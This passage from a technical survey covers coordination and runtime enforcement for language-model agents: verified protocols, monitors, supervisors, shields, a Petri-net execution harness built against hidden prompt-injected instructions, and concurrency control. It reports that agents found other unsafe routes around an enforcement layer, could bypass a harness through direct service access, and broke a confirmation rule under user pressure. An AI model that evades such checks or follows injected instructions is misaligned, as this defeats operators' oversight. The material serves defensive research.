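One of the generated protocols contained almost the same deadlock as the one between agents A and B. A developer held the code repository and asked for the build server, while the agent responsible for automatic tests held the build server and asked for the repository. In the repaired version, the developer no longer takes the build server, so neither agent ever holds one resource while asking for the other.

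Other deadlocks were harder to foresee. In a task where seven agents write a survey paper, a data analyst answered one request from each of four researchers and then stopped. If the reviewer later sent a researcher back to revise, the researcher could ask the analyst for new figures and wait indefinitely, while the reviewer waited for the researcher and the editor waited for the reviewer. TLC's counterexample had 97 steps. After two repairs, the analyst accepted requests until every researcher had finished, and TLC explored 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

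### How well the design stage worked

Xia and colleagues tested TraceFix on 48 tasks of their own, drawn from sixteen settings such as software builds, hospital consultations and chip production, each at three levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the protocols. TLC accepted 30 of the 48 (62.5%) at the first attempt, and the other 18 needed one to four repairs. Fourteen of the 16 protocols for easy tasks passed at the first attempt, compared with four of the 16 for hard tasks.

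Of the 29 failed attempts, 20 deadlocked, five ran out of time, three had syntax errors and one left messages unread. All 29 were in tasks with message channels. Claude solved the nine tasks that used only locks on the first attempt, including one with seven dining philosophers, by giving the locks a fixed order. In DPBench, by contrast, models that played the philosophers often deadlocked. Writing a protocol for all the philosophers is apparently easier for a model than choosing one philosopher's move without knowing what the others will do.

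The search is exhaustive only for a fixed number of agents and, by default, at most three messages per channel. If a run would exceed the message limit, TLC reports a violation instead of ignoring the run. To check whether the limit had hidden any errors, Xia and colleagues repeated the search with limits of three, five and seven messages on the five hard tasks with the most channels. Four passed at every limit. The fifth ran past the five minutes allowed at all three limits, so the check was inconclusive for that protocol.

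When TLC could not finish within the time limit, the model sometimes made the search smaller by simplifying how agents retry after a failure. The guarantee then holds for the simplified protocol, which may no longer cover everything the task requires.

The final searches each took less than a minute, and half took less than a second. The whole design stage took about ten minutes and $4.33 per task, mostly for the model's reasoning. A team can reuse a verified protocol for many runs, so this time and money matter less the more often it repeats the task.

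### Four ways to run the agents

Xia and colleagues then ran all 48 tasks in simulation with four runtimes, the programs that connect the agents to each other and to the shared resources:

- With the **topology monitor**, agents request locks and send messages themselves. The monitor rejects anything outside the topology, and a lock that is in use makes the next agent wait.
- With the **mediator**, a program carries out all lock and message operations on the agents' behalf, so that they cannot depart from the protocol.
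- With **prompts only**, agents have the same tools and also get instructions from the protocol, but nothing checks their requests against the topology.
- With **chat only**, agents share a chat room and have no locks, channels or protocol.

Each task ran three times for every combination of runtime, model (two were tested) and zero, one or two deliberate faults, for a total of 3,456 runs. The table covers the stronger model, GPT-5 mini, with 432 runs per runtime. The fourth column gives the share of tool calls in which an agent tried to use a resource that another agent held.

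| Runtime | Objectives met on average | Runs with all objectives met | Calls that met a resource in use | Deadlock or livelock | Mean duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topology monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 93 s |
| Prompts only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 7.3% | 21.1% | 136 s |
| Mediator | 78.4% | 44.7% | 1.9% | 4.5% | 125 s |
| Chat only | 75.0% | 29.3% | 61.2% | 32.6% | 229 s |

The mediator had the fewest deadlocks, but its agents met all their objectives in only 44.7% of runs. Deadlock and livelock can explain only a small part of the failures, since at least half of all its runs fell short without either. Xia and colleagues attribute the failures to tools that failed unexpectedly. Under the topology monitor, an agent whose build fails can retry or try another approach. The mediator could not adapt and left the objective unfinished, often one of the last few. Two thirds of the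 runs contained at least one deliberate fault, so the ability to adapt mattered a great deal in this test.

Strict enforcement does not necessarily reduce how much work gets done. If a protocol had a branch for each kind of tool failure, a mediator could follow that branch when the failure occurred. However, the designer would have to anticipate those failures, and language models are useful partly because they can handle problems that nobody anticipated.

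How the methods compare also depends on the model. When the weaker GPT-5 nano replaced GPT-5 mini, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 percentage points under the monitor and the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points with prompts or chat only. With nano, the mediator did better than prompts alone. The monitor also rejected more requests with nano, 2,350 compared with 1,354 for mini.

A single GPT-5 mini agent that did all the work in sequence took about 304 seconds per run, more than three times as long as the monitored team, but cost $0.10, compared with $0.19 for the team. When speed doesn't matter, using one agent avoids the coordination problem altogether.

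### Why deadlocks remained after verification

TLC had verified every protocol, yet 8.8% of the monitored runs ended in deadlock or livelock. The proof covers only agents that follow the program's order of steps, and at runtime that order is only an instruction in the prompt. The monitor checks whether an agent is ever allowed to take a given lock, but not whether it is allowed to take it at that moment.

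For example, a verified protocol might require A and B to take the main branch R before the test database D. The topology still permits B to take either, so the monitor would let B take D first, and that one violation can cause a deadlock.

Verification still helped in a further experiment, in which Xia and colleagues ran 15 tasks under the same monitor, each with one protocol that had passed TLC's check and one that had failed it. Across 270 runs, deadlock or livelock occurred in 31.1% of those with failed protocols and 14.1% of those with accepted ones, while the average share of objectives met rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The difference was largest with deliberate faults and smallest without them, probably because retries lead agents into the parts of a protocol that contain mistakes. Results were mixed for tasks whose first protocol had failed only by exceeding the time limit, which fits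 the suspicion that simplifying a protocol can remove something it needs.

This experiment included the developer and the test agent with the circular locks. Their flawed protocol never deadlocked in nine runs, although TLC had shown that a deadlock was possible. With two deliberate faults, however, the agents met only 70.8% of their objectives under this protocol, compared with 100% under the repaired one. A few tests without faults would have found nothing wrong with the flawed protocol.

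Xia and colleagues suggest closing the gap with a counter that records each agent's position in its program, so that the monitor can reject a step that comes too early. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) does something similar for a single agent. The developer defines a set of states and the tools that the agent may use in each. At every turn the model gets only the tools for the current state, and the program refuses any other call before it has an effect. When the developer defines the protocol, Concordat also checks that every state can lead to a permitted end. *XFlow* (2026) likewise compiles a written protocol into a runtime that controls access to tools and records each change of state.

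Sikaroudi tested the method on airline customer service, where the agent must get an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking. Simulated customers answered the first request for confirmation with "just do it and stop asking". An ordinary agent with the rule in its prompt made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 with GPT-4.1. With Concordat there were none, but this was guaranteed because the program that releases the tools and the measure of success both check for the same words. The ordinary agent's failure rate under this mild pressure is more informative. When customers cooperated, neither agent broke the rule.

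The agent completed nearly as many tasks with the restriction as without it. With Haiku, the agent under Concordat completed 105 of the 128 tasks and the ordinary agent 112, a difference that could be due to chance. In most of the runs where only the ordinary agent succeeded, the restricted one had given up and transferred the customer to a human, much as the mediator's agents left objectives unfinished. Sikaroudi then added three sentences to the prompt, telling the agent not to treat pushback as a confirmation or a reason to transfer the customer, but to say it needed a clear "yes", restate the change and ask again. With GPT-4.1 and the new prompt, the restricted agent completed 22 of 50 tasks and the ordinary one 20. Because the model and the prompt changed together, the improvement may be due to the model and not the prompt.

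## Enforcing the rules while the agents run

An enforcement layer such as Concordat can guarantee that an agent follows a rule, even with no information about how the model chooses its next call. But no such layer can enforce certain requirements, which security researchers identified long before language models used tools.

### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider analysed monitors that observe a program one step at a time and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

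The monitor can judge a run only by the steps taken so far. If those steps break the rule as they stand, it must stop the program even if later steps might fix the violation, because the program could end before taking them. The monitor must also reject a forbidden run after finitely many steps, or it never rejects it at all. Every enforceable rule is therefore a safety property, meaning that any run that breaks it has a beginning that no continuation can repair.

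Mutual exclusion is such a rule. The monitor needs one variable, the current holder of R, and refuses "B takes R" whenever that holder is A. This check does not depend on either agent's policy. Freedom from starvation is a liveness property, so no such monitor can enforce it.

Some safety properties are unenforceable too. For example, a monitor cannot enforce the ten-minute deadline on requests for D, because time keeps passing after it stops the agents. Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce a limit counted in steps. If the agents may take at most 50 steps while A waits, the monitor can halt them all before the 51st. That satisfies the rule, although A still does not have D.

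Enforcement layers for AI agents usually return an error and let the agent try something else. According to Schneider, letting a monitor respond this way does not enlarge the set of rules it can enforce. He also notes that several monitors used together enforce all their rules. But they may leave the agents unable to do anything, as the locks on R and D did to A and B.

### Monitors that change what an agent does

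Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors with more options. Some can drop individual actions, some can insert their own, and an edit automaton can do both, which also lets it delay or replace an action. A good monitor has to be *sound*, meaning its output always obeys the rule, and *transparent*, meaning it does not change the effect of runs that already obey the rule.

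In one of their examples, every program takes a shared resource, uses it up to twice and releases it, but the owner now wants to allow only one use. A monitor that can only stop programs would have to stop a program before its second use, leaving the resource locked. A monitor that can drop actions skips the second use and allows the release. A monitor that can insert actions releases the resource itself and then stops the program, much as an expiring lease does.

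The example works because the monitor's designer knows every run the programs can produce. Ligatti and colleagues prove that if a program can take any sequence of actions, and the monitor must deal with each action before the next one comes, even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties. If the monitor changes a sequence that breaks the rule so far, it also interferes with any longer sequence that begins the same way but would have obeyed the rule in the end. Learned agents come close to these conditions, because nobody can rule out a sequence of actions in advance and an agent usually needs the result of one tool call before it can choose the next.

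A monitor that can delay actions can enforce more rules than one that cannot. In a market where buyers must pay for the apples they take, such a monitor, called an edit automaton, can hold back "take" until "pay" arrives, then let both through. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker extended this to runs that never end. The method works if every permitted endless run keeps reaching points where its actions so far obey the rule, and every forbidden one eventually stops reaching such points.

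The rule "whoever takes a resource must eventually release it" meets this condition with one resource but not with two. Suppose an agent takes R, takes D, releases R, takes R again, releases D, takes D again, and so on. It always releases what it takes, but after the first step there is never a moment when both resources are free. A monitor waiting for such a moment would hold the actions back forever.

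To hold an action back, the monitor must also be able to make it appear to the agent that the action has happened. Ligatti and colleagues observe that this is impossible for an email if the agent's next step depends on the reply. Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) analyses gates that must decide on each tool call before an irreversible effect occurs. Even a gate that evaluates every condition correctly can enforce only safety properties, and only those its memory can track. For example, it cannot ensure that a confirmation follows every payment, because it cannot recall a payment once it has gone out, and refusing the payment would also block agents that would have confirmed. Letting the gate substitute another action does not change this.

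The three requirements for A and B therefore call for different powers:

| Requirement | What the enforcement layer must be able to do | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Refuse a request | Every access goes through the layer |
| Freedom from deadlock | Refuse a request early enough | A model of what each agent may still need |
| Freedom from starvation | Choose who goes next | Holders that finish, or a safe way to take the resource back |

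To prevent the deadlock between A and B, the layer has to refuse one of their first requests, because once A holds R and B holds D it is too late. To address starvation, the layer can serve requests in order of arrival, so that B never gets D twice while A waits. Keeping to this order is a safety property, but it guarantees A a turn only if B eventually releases D or the layer can take D away.

### Supervisory control

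In 1987 the control theorists Ramadge and Wonham published a method for computing which requests an enforcement layer should refuse and when. The resulting layer is called a supervisor. It can refuse *controllable* events, such as taking a lock or calling a tool. It cannot prevent *uncontrollable* events, such as a failed test, a human's decision or a machine fault.

Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, apply the method to language-model agents. Given a model of the system, a list of forbidden states and a list of acceptable end states, it works as follows:

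1. List every state that the system can reach, and remove the forbidden ones.
2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state. Repeat this until no such state is left.
3. Remove every state from which no sequence of events leads to an acceptable end without passing through a removed state.
4. Step 3 may have created new cases for step 2, so alternate between the two until nothing changes.
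5. While the agents run, refuse every controllable action that leads to a removed state.

Let Q be the set of reachable states and B the set of forbidden states. Step 2 starts from W₀ = Q \ B and forms Wⱼ₊₁ by keeping only the states of Wⱼ from which no uncontrollable event leads outside Wⱼ. Step 3 makes the supervisor *nonblocking*, meaning the agents can still finish from any state they reach. Without this step, a supervisor that refused everything could count as a success.

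For A and B, the locks already enforce mutual exclusion, so no state is forbidden and the first two steps remove nothing. Step 3 removes the state in which A holds only R and B holds only D, because neither agent can finish from there. The supervisor therefore refuses "B takes D" while A holds only R, and "A takes R" while B holds only D. The banker's algorithm would refuse the same moves. The two priorities failed when A spent ten minutes merging before it was ready for D, but the supervisor's refusals still apply in that case because they depend on which agent holds which resource.

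Now suppose that B starts a test program that opens D when it is ready, instead of taking D directly. Only the start of the program is controllable. If A holds only R while the program is starting up, the deadlock can form without any further permission, so step 2 removes that state as well. The supervisor must therefore intervene earlier, by forbidding B to start the program while A holds only R and forbidding A to take R while the program is starting up.

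If two sets of states both meet the conditions of steps 1 to 3, so does their union. A largest such set therefore exists, and the procedure finds it. The resulting supervisor is *maximally permissive*, meaning that any other safe, nonblocking supervisor must refuse everything this one refuses in every state the other can reach. If the procedure removes the initial state, no safe and nonblocking supervisor exists.

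The guarantee covers every order in which the agents might make requests, so it doesn't depend on estimating what a policy is likely to do. But nonblocking means only that a way to finish exists. An agent may never take it, and the supervisor cannot force it to. The computation also has to cover all reachable states, which becomes a problem in large systems.

### Shields

Shields apply the same idea to learned policies. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield as a layer that treats the policy as a black box and overrides its choice only when the run would otherwise violate the specification.

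A supervisor only refuses an action and leaves the agent to choose another. A shield may also replace the action, which suits robots and vehicles because they cannot always wait for a new proposal. For example, a car that is not allowed to continue at its current speed has to brake immediately.

Shields also differ in when they act. *Pre-shielding* applies the shield while the policy is being computed, for example during training, so the policy avoids bad actions from the start. Any change to the rules requires computing the policy again. *Post-shielding* adds the shield to a finished policy, so when the rules change, often only the shield has to change. CS-PIBT, the collision shield for path-finding robots, is usually a post-shield, although Suzuki and Okumura also used it during training.

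Most post-shields enforce only safety. Anand and colleagues built one that also enforces liveness, for example that a robot keeps returning to a charging station. Their shield uses a graph of possible moves to find those that bring the robot closer to what it still has to do, then raises their probability in the policy's output. A parameter sets the strength of this adjustment, and the operator can change it during the run, for instance when the battery is low.

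This does not contradict Schneider's result, because the shield has a model of possible futures and chooses moves itself. In a repository, the corresponding shield would have to make agent B finish its test and release D. It could release a lock for B but could not write B's code.

### Mutual exclusion with one extra place

Gu and Zhu describe the state of the system with a Petri net, a diagram of *places* that hold marks and *transitions* that move them. A transition can fire only if its input places hold enough marks. When it fires, it removes those marks and puts new ones in its output places.

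Adding one place that starts with a single mark enforces mutual exclusion on R. "A takes R" and "B takes R" each remove a mark from it, and "A releases R" and "B releases R" each put one back.

| Event | Marks in the extra place | Users of R from A | Users of R from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A takes R | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B asks for R and gets a refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A releases R | 1 | 0 | 0 |
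| B takes R | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Write m for the marks in the extra place, and a and b for the number of users of R from A and from B. Taking R lowers m by one and raises a or b by one, and releasing R does the reverse. Hence

m + a + b = 1

after any sequence of requests. Since m cannot be negative, a + b is never more than 1. The argument is the same as for Dijkstra's semaphore, but the semaphore relied on each agent to perform P before it touched R. Here, the enforcement layer carries out the action itself, and only after the transition has fired.

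An extra place that enforces a rule in this way is a *monitor place*. It can enforce any rule of the form

η₁y₁ + η₂y₂ + … + ηₙyₙ ≤ β,

where yᵢ counts how often action i has happened and the coefficients ηᵢ and the limit β are whole numbers, with β not negative. The place starts with β marks. Action i removes ηᵢ marks if ηᵢ is positive and adds −ηᵢ marks if it is negative. For mutual exclusion, the rule is that the number of times agents have taken R, minus the number of times they have released it, is at most 1. This works without listing any states, provided that every action that removes marks is controllable.

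One monitor place for R and one for D still allow the deadlock, because each enforces only its own rule. A third monitor place prevents the deadlock. Like the other two, it starts with one mark, which an agent removes when it takes its first resource and puts back when it takes its second. At most one of the two agents can then hold exactly one resource, so the state where A holds R and B holds D is unreachable. Together, the three places refuse the same requests as the supervisor in the original example, without the test program.

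### Gu and Zhu's execution harness

The harness that Gu and Zhu propose stands between a language model and its tools. They assume that an attacker may have hidden instructions in anything the model reads and that the model may follow them. When the model proposes a tool call, the harness makes four checks:

1. The interface can match the proposal to a transition of the net.
2. A validator accepts the content, for example because the recipient is on a list of permitted addresses.
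3. The net has the marks that the transition needs.
4. The supervisor permits the transition in the current state.

If all four succeed, the harness executes the call. Otherwise the model gets an error message and may propose something else. Tool results, human decisions, incoming messages and incidents are uncontrollable transitions, which the harness records when they occur.

For each permission, the designer decides whether an action *spends* it or only *tests* it. If deploying software only tests whether an approval exists, one approval allows any number of deployments, and an attacker can use an old one again. If each deployment spends a mark and only a human's approval creates one, then

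deployments ≤ approvals + initial marks,

however the request is worded. A mark can also carry a fingerprint of the file that the human approved, so that an agent cannot use the approval for a different file.

Gu and Zhu work this out for an agent that releases software. The agent plans a patch, has it tested and scanned for security problems, obtains a human's approval and starts the rollout. An incident can freeze all releases at any time, and no release may go live during a freeze. In the first realistic version of the model, a rollout that has started goes live without any further step by the agent. An incident could therefore occur during a rollout, and the rollout could then finish during the freeze. The harness can't block either event. The procedure therefore removes every state with a rollout under way, so no safe supervisor can allow a deployment.

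Step 3 makes this worse because an approval that nobody can use leaves the run without an acceptable end, so the supervisor would have to refuse the human's approval. If approvals and test results are also uncontrollable, which is more realistic, no safe and nonblocking supervisor exists. Gu and Zhu solved the problem by splitting the rollout into a preparation step and a "publish" step that the harness can refuse. The supervisor then has to exclude only two of the 32 reachable states, those in which a release has gone live during a freeze.

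They also simulated attacks using a script instead of a language model, with 10,000 runs for each attack rate. Without a harness, about 15% of the runs ended in an unauthorised deployment even when there was no attack, because the script sometimes proposed steps too early. A classifier that blocked only malicious proposals could not prevent these deployments. With the harness there were no unauthorised deployments at any attack rate, which follows from the design because the net does not allow a rollout without an approval. The harness also refused about 1.5 harmless but premature proposals per run. The script continued after a refusal, but a language model might give up.

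The harness does not check the content of a permitted action. If a human approves a patch with a hidden back door, the net allows the agent to deploy it. Gu and Zhu leave such cases to the validator, which they do not analyse.

### Agents that ask again

In classical supervisory control, refusing an event uses no resources. But a language-model agent may propose the same action again after being refused, and every proposal requires a call to the model. Gu and Zhu show that the maximally permissive supervisor can be a poor choice in this setting.

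In their example, an agent can reach its goal directly or through a room. At the start, it proposes the room with probability a and the direct way with probability 1 − a. In the room, it proposes a forbidden action with probability b and the exit with probability 1 − b. Entering the room is safe, so the maximally permissive supervisor allows it and refuses only the forbidden action. A stricter supervisor keeps the agent out of the room.

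In the room, the agent makes b/(1 − b) forbidden proposals on average before it proposes the exit. Since it enters with probability a, the permissive supervisor makes ab/(1 − b) refusals on average. The stricter one makes a/(1 − a), all of them at the start. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.99, for example because a hidden instruction keeps demanding the forbidden action, the results are:

| | Maximally permissive | Stricter |
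|---|---|---|
| Average number of refusals | 49.5 | 1 |
| Average number of model calls | 51 | 2 |
| Chance of using up 20 calls without reaching the goal | 41% | About one in a million |

As b approaches 1, the ratio between the two costs grows without limit.

Gu and Zhu therefore refine the maximally permissive supervisor with an estimate of how often the agent proposes each action. The refined supervisor also refuses a safe action if allowing it would lead to a higher expected cost than refusing it. Because the refinement only adds refusals, a wrong estimate cannot make the supervisor unsafe, but it can raise the expected cost. If the true values in the example were a = 0.99 and b = 0.01, the refined supervisor would need 100 calls on average and the maximally permissive one 2.

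For the release agent, the refinement affects whether the tests or the security scan run first. Suppose a hidden instruction can make the agent demand deployment when the tests are done but the scan is not. If the probability of this demand exceeds 43/60 (about 72%), the refined supervisor requires the scan to run first, so this situation never arises. At a probability of 98%, the attack adds about 1.2 refusals per run with the scan first, compared with 24.4 if either check may run first. One more monitor place enforces the order.

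The calculation behind these figures assumes that an agent's proposals depend only on the current state, not on earlier refusals. After a refusal, real models may change their approach, repeat the same call every time or abandon the task. The calculation also assumes that the harness does not tell the agent which actions the supervisor permits. Concordat, however, offers the model only the permitted tools. This may reduce retries, but Gu and Zhu point out that such a list also helps an attacker. Ray adds that recordings of an agent without a gate may not predict how it will perform with one, because blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next.

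### From the model to the running system

So far, the guarantee concerns the net. Gu and Zhu prove that safety carries over to the running system under four assumptions, and they show for each one what can go wrong if it fails:

1. **The net starts in the right state.** If it initially contains an approval that no human gave, the agent can use it.
2. **The net stays in step with the system.** If the interface mistakes a command to delete the production database for one to delete a test copy, the harness approves the wrong action.
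3. **Every state that the net treats as safe really is safe.** If the designer forgot to list leaked passwords as forbidden, the supervisor does nothing to prevent a leak.
4. **Nothing bypasses the harness.** An agent with direct access to the deployment service can ignore it. The harness can also make a wrong decision if nobody reports an incident to it.

The proof goes through the run one step at a time. The net and the system match at the start, and every later step keeps them matched. Since the supervisor keeps the net out of forbidden states, the system stays safe too.

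Operators can prevent agents from bypassing the harness by running them in a sandbox and giving the tool passwords only to a trusted program. A sandbox cannot ensure that outside events are reported, so the harness may have to check the incident service for a freeze before it allows a release. This check is reliable only if no incident occurs between the check and the release. With several agents, the harness must also handle requests one at a time. If it checked requests from A and B for R simultaneously, the mark could be in place for both, recreating the original race inside the enforcement layer. Gu and Zhu consider the interface that translates text into transitions the most error-prone part.

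### Rules written by hand

Many enforcement systems for language-model agents check each tool call against rules written by a developer instead of computing a supervisor. Each AgentSpec rule specifies an event that triggers a check, the conditions to test and the response. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which focuses on the order of calls. A rule might require the agent to identify a customer before it opens that customer's order. While the model is generating a tool call, a solver checks whether the call would break a rule, given the earlier calls. If it would, Agent-C has the model generate another.

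Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. With open-weight models, unprotected agents complied with the rules 38% of the time on average, compared with 82% under AgentSpec and 100% under Agent-C. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed in compliance with the rules from 71.8% to 75.2%. Because Agent-C is designed to ensure perfect compliance, the result for completed tasks is more informative. It shows that the agent could usually find a permitted way to do its work.

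Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, translate rules into small automata that block a call only if it would make the rule impossible to satisfy. The rule "whoever takes R must later release it" illustrates Schneider's limit, because if an agent keeps R, the checker records a violation only when the session ends.

None of these systems computes which seemingly harmless actions lead to trouble later. With a rule that each resource may have only one holder, they would let A take R and B take D, because neither call breaks the rule. A developer could add the rule "B may not take D while A holds only R", but would first have to notice the deadlock. A supervisor computes this restriction from its model, so someone has to write the model rather than the extra rule.

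Writing rules or models can introduce errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and cites a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. It also reports a study of customer-service agents in which the enforcement layer blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. That finding comes from a single study, and Agent-C's results on a similar benchmark were much better. In both cases, the outcome depended on what the agents did after an action was refused.

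## Locking, retrying and repairing work on shared data

An agent may act on data that another agent has changed since the first one read it. Agents can therefore respect every write lock and still leave a wrong result. Database designers have worked on this problem since the 1970s. Their standard of correctness is serializability, which means that agents working at the same time must produce a result they could also have produced by working one after another.

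### Serializability

Suppose A and B each add an account to the list of test accounts in D. If they work one after another, in either order, the list ends up with both new accounts. If both read the old list and the second write erases the first, only one new account remains. Neither order produces that result, so the run is not serializable. If the two orders would lead to different results, either result is acceptable under the definition.

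*CoAgent* requires that each agent read what it would have read at its place in the order, and that all the data end up as that order would have left them.

Trying out every order is impractical, since ten agents already have 3,628,800. Databases use a simpler test, which draws an arrow from agent X to agent Y in three cases:

- Y read something that X had written.
- Y overwrote something that X had written.
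- Y overwrote something that X had read.

In each case X's step came first, so X must come before Y in the order. If the arrows form no loop, the agents can be ordered so that every arrow points forwards. Working in that order gives the same readings and the same final data. If there is a loop, some agent would have to come before itself. A few runs with a loop still happen to give a correct result, but the test rejects those too.

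### Two classical methods

Under *two-phase locking*, an agent takes a shared lock on each item it reads and an exclusive lock on each item it writes. Several agents can hold shared locks on the same item at once, but an exclusive lock prevents any other agent from locking it. In the usual form, the agent holds all its locks until its work is complete.

The proof that no loop can form resembles the one for numbered resources. Let t(X) be the moment when X gets its last lock. An arrow from X to Y means that Y got a lock only after X had released a conflicting one. X releases nothing before t(X), so t(X) < t(Y). A loop would therefore imply t(X) < t(X), which is impossible. But agents using this method can still deadlock, because they wait for locks while holding others.

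Cursor replaced its locks with a simple form of *optimistic concurrency control*. In the full method, an agent makes all its changes in a private copy. When it finishes, the system publishes the changes only if nothing the agent read has since changed. Otherwise the system discards them and the agent starts again. No agent waits for another, so there is no deadlock, but an agent may have to start again many times.

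Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that language models' long reasoning pauses cause problems for both locking and optimistic control. Locks make other agents wait, and a conflict under optimistic control wastes minutes of paid work. Yang and colleagues conclude that neither method is better in general, and that the choice depends on how often agents conflict and how much time and money are lost to waiting and repeating work.

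The longer an agent pauses between reading and writing, the more likely it is that the data has changed. As a rough example, suppose an agent reads 200 files, and other agents change each file once a day on average, at random times. If the agent takes five minutes between reading and writing, the chance that at least one file changes in that time is about 50%. For a database transaction that takes five milliseconds, the chance is about one in 86,000.

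Optimistic control is also difficult to use on live systems because it needs a private copy, and an agent repairing a running server cluster has to apply a change to find out whether it works. The lack of a private copy also causes difficulty for locking when the system has to undo a deadlock victim's work.

### Two correct agents and a wrong result

*CoAgent* recorded such a failure on Kubernetes, a system that runs software on a cluster of machines. A faulty update had put three services on a bad image (the packaged software a service runs from), and a repair agent had to find and fix all of them. Meanwhile, a second agent had to prepare a canary for one of the three, called geo, with whatever image geo was using. A canary is a trial copy that gets a small share of live traffic at the next release.

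| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The faulty update puts geo and two other services on the bad image |
| – | The repair agent lists all services and finds three to fix |
| 4.5 | The canary agent reads geo's image, which is still the bad one |
| 6.1 | The canary agent creates the canary with that image |
| 8.2 | The repair agent fixes the three services on its list |

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. This couldn't have happened if one agent had finished before the other started. If the repair agent had gone first, the canary agent would have copied the good image. If the canary agent had gone first, the repair agent would have found four services to fix, including the canary. The arrows also rule out both orders, because they run in both directions. The canary agent read geo's image before the repair agent overwrote it, which gives an arrow from the canary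 agent to the repair agent. The repair agent read the list of services before the canary agent added to it, which gives an arrow in the opposite direction.

The agents never wrote to the same object, so the common precaution of giving each agent its own files or services to change would not have helped. *CoAgent* concludes that a stronger model would not have acted differently, since every reading was correct when the agent made it. That seems slightly too strong. The repair agent's final check did list the new canary, but the agent decided that it was outside its task, and a more suspicious model might have investigated it.

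The same pattern occurs with shared budgets. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) tested transfers from different accounts that drew on one team budget, which had room for 50 of them. About 80 went through when the system checked each transfer separately beforehand.

### An order fixed at launch

*CoAgent* proposes a protocol called MTPO (monotonic trajectory pre-order). When data change, the system notifies the agents that have read them, and each agent normally repairs the part of its work that depended on the old data, rather than waiting or restarting.

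Notifying every agent of every change can lead to livelock. Suppose x and y are both 64. One agent must set x to half of y, and the other must set y to half of x. Both read 64 and write 32. Each then learns that the other number has changed and writes 16, then 8, and so on without end.

MTPO prevents this by giving every agent a rank at launch and sending notices only from earlier-ranked agents to later-ranked ones. If the agent responsible for x ranks first, it writes 32 and gets no notices. The other agent learns that x is now 32, changes y to 16 and stops. That is what the two would have produced one after the other. The protocol has three rules:

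1. **Reading.** An agent gets the data as the agents ranked before it, and its own changes, have left them. The system hides later-ranked agents' changes by using a saved copy or a recorded result. Where it has neither, it undoes those changes temporarily.
2. **Notices.** If an earlier-ranked agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the later agent gets the new value before its next step. It then decides whether its plan depends on the change and repairs only what does.
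3. **Writing.** Changes take effect immediately. If an earlier-ranked agent is late and a later-ranked one has already changed the same object, the system undoes the later change, applies the earlier one and then deals with the later one again. If the later change simply replaced the whole value, the system only records the earlier one, because it would have disappeared anyway.

The third rule requires every operation to have an inverse, which the tool's developer must register in advance. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves the database's structure and contents so that a script can restore them. The system refuses actions that have no inverse, such as sending an email or making a payment, until every earlier-ranked agent has finished.

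In the canary case, the repair agent ranked first, so its list was correct without the canary, which belonged to a later-ranked agent. Only the canary agent's reading of geo's image was out of date. The canary agent got a notice when the repair agent changed the image. It then read the image again and corrected one field of the canary, finishing 6.4 seconds after the change.

The study ran the case under every method:

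| Method | Total time | Correct image | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 50.2 s | Yes | No conflict |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No | The canary kept the bad image |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Yes | The agents deadlocked after about 16 s, and the canary agent had to start again |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | Yes | The canary agent failed the check and lost about 32 s of work |
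| MTPO | 32.8 s | Yes | The canary agent corrected one field |

The agents deadlocked because both had started by reading widely and held shared locks on what they had read. The canary agent then needed an exclusive lock on part of what the repair agent had read, and the repair agent needed one on geo, which the canary agent had read. Under optimistic control, the canary agent failed because it had read the whole cluster at the start, so all three repairs counted as conflicts, although only one was relevant to its task.

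### Ten contended workloads

The canary case is one of ten in the study, five from a benchmark of office tasks and five from a benchmark of cluster repairs. The original tasks did not conflict, so the researchers wrote a conflicting second task for each. They ran every method ten times on each workload, with two agents using DeepSeek v4 flash. A run counted as correct only if its result matched that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

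| Method | Speed compared with serial | Tokens compared with serial | Conflicts per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | About the same | Not handled |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | Substantially more | 0.81 deadlocks |
| Optimistic control | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 aborts |
| MTPO | 1.4× | 1.15× | No deadlocks or aborts |

Without coordination, only 13% of runs were correct. MTPO came within about five percentage points of serial execution in correctness and kept most of the possible speedup from using two agents. Both classical methods also produced far more correct runs than no coordination, but they eliminated the speed advantage of running two agents at once.

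The researchers built every pair of tasks to conflict, so the figures measure the effect of a conflict, not how often one occurs. MTPO's advantage also comes partly from its notices, which name the changed object and give its new value, whereas an agent that failed the optimistic check in the canary case learned nothing about where the conflict lay. Yang and colleagues suggest explaining the conflict to an agent whose work the system rejects. An optimistic method that did so might waste less work, but the study did not include one.

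### Where the guarantee depends on the model

*CoAgent* proves that MTPO produces the result of the launch order under three assumptions about the agents:

1. Each agent would succeed if it worked alone.
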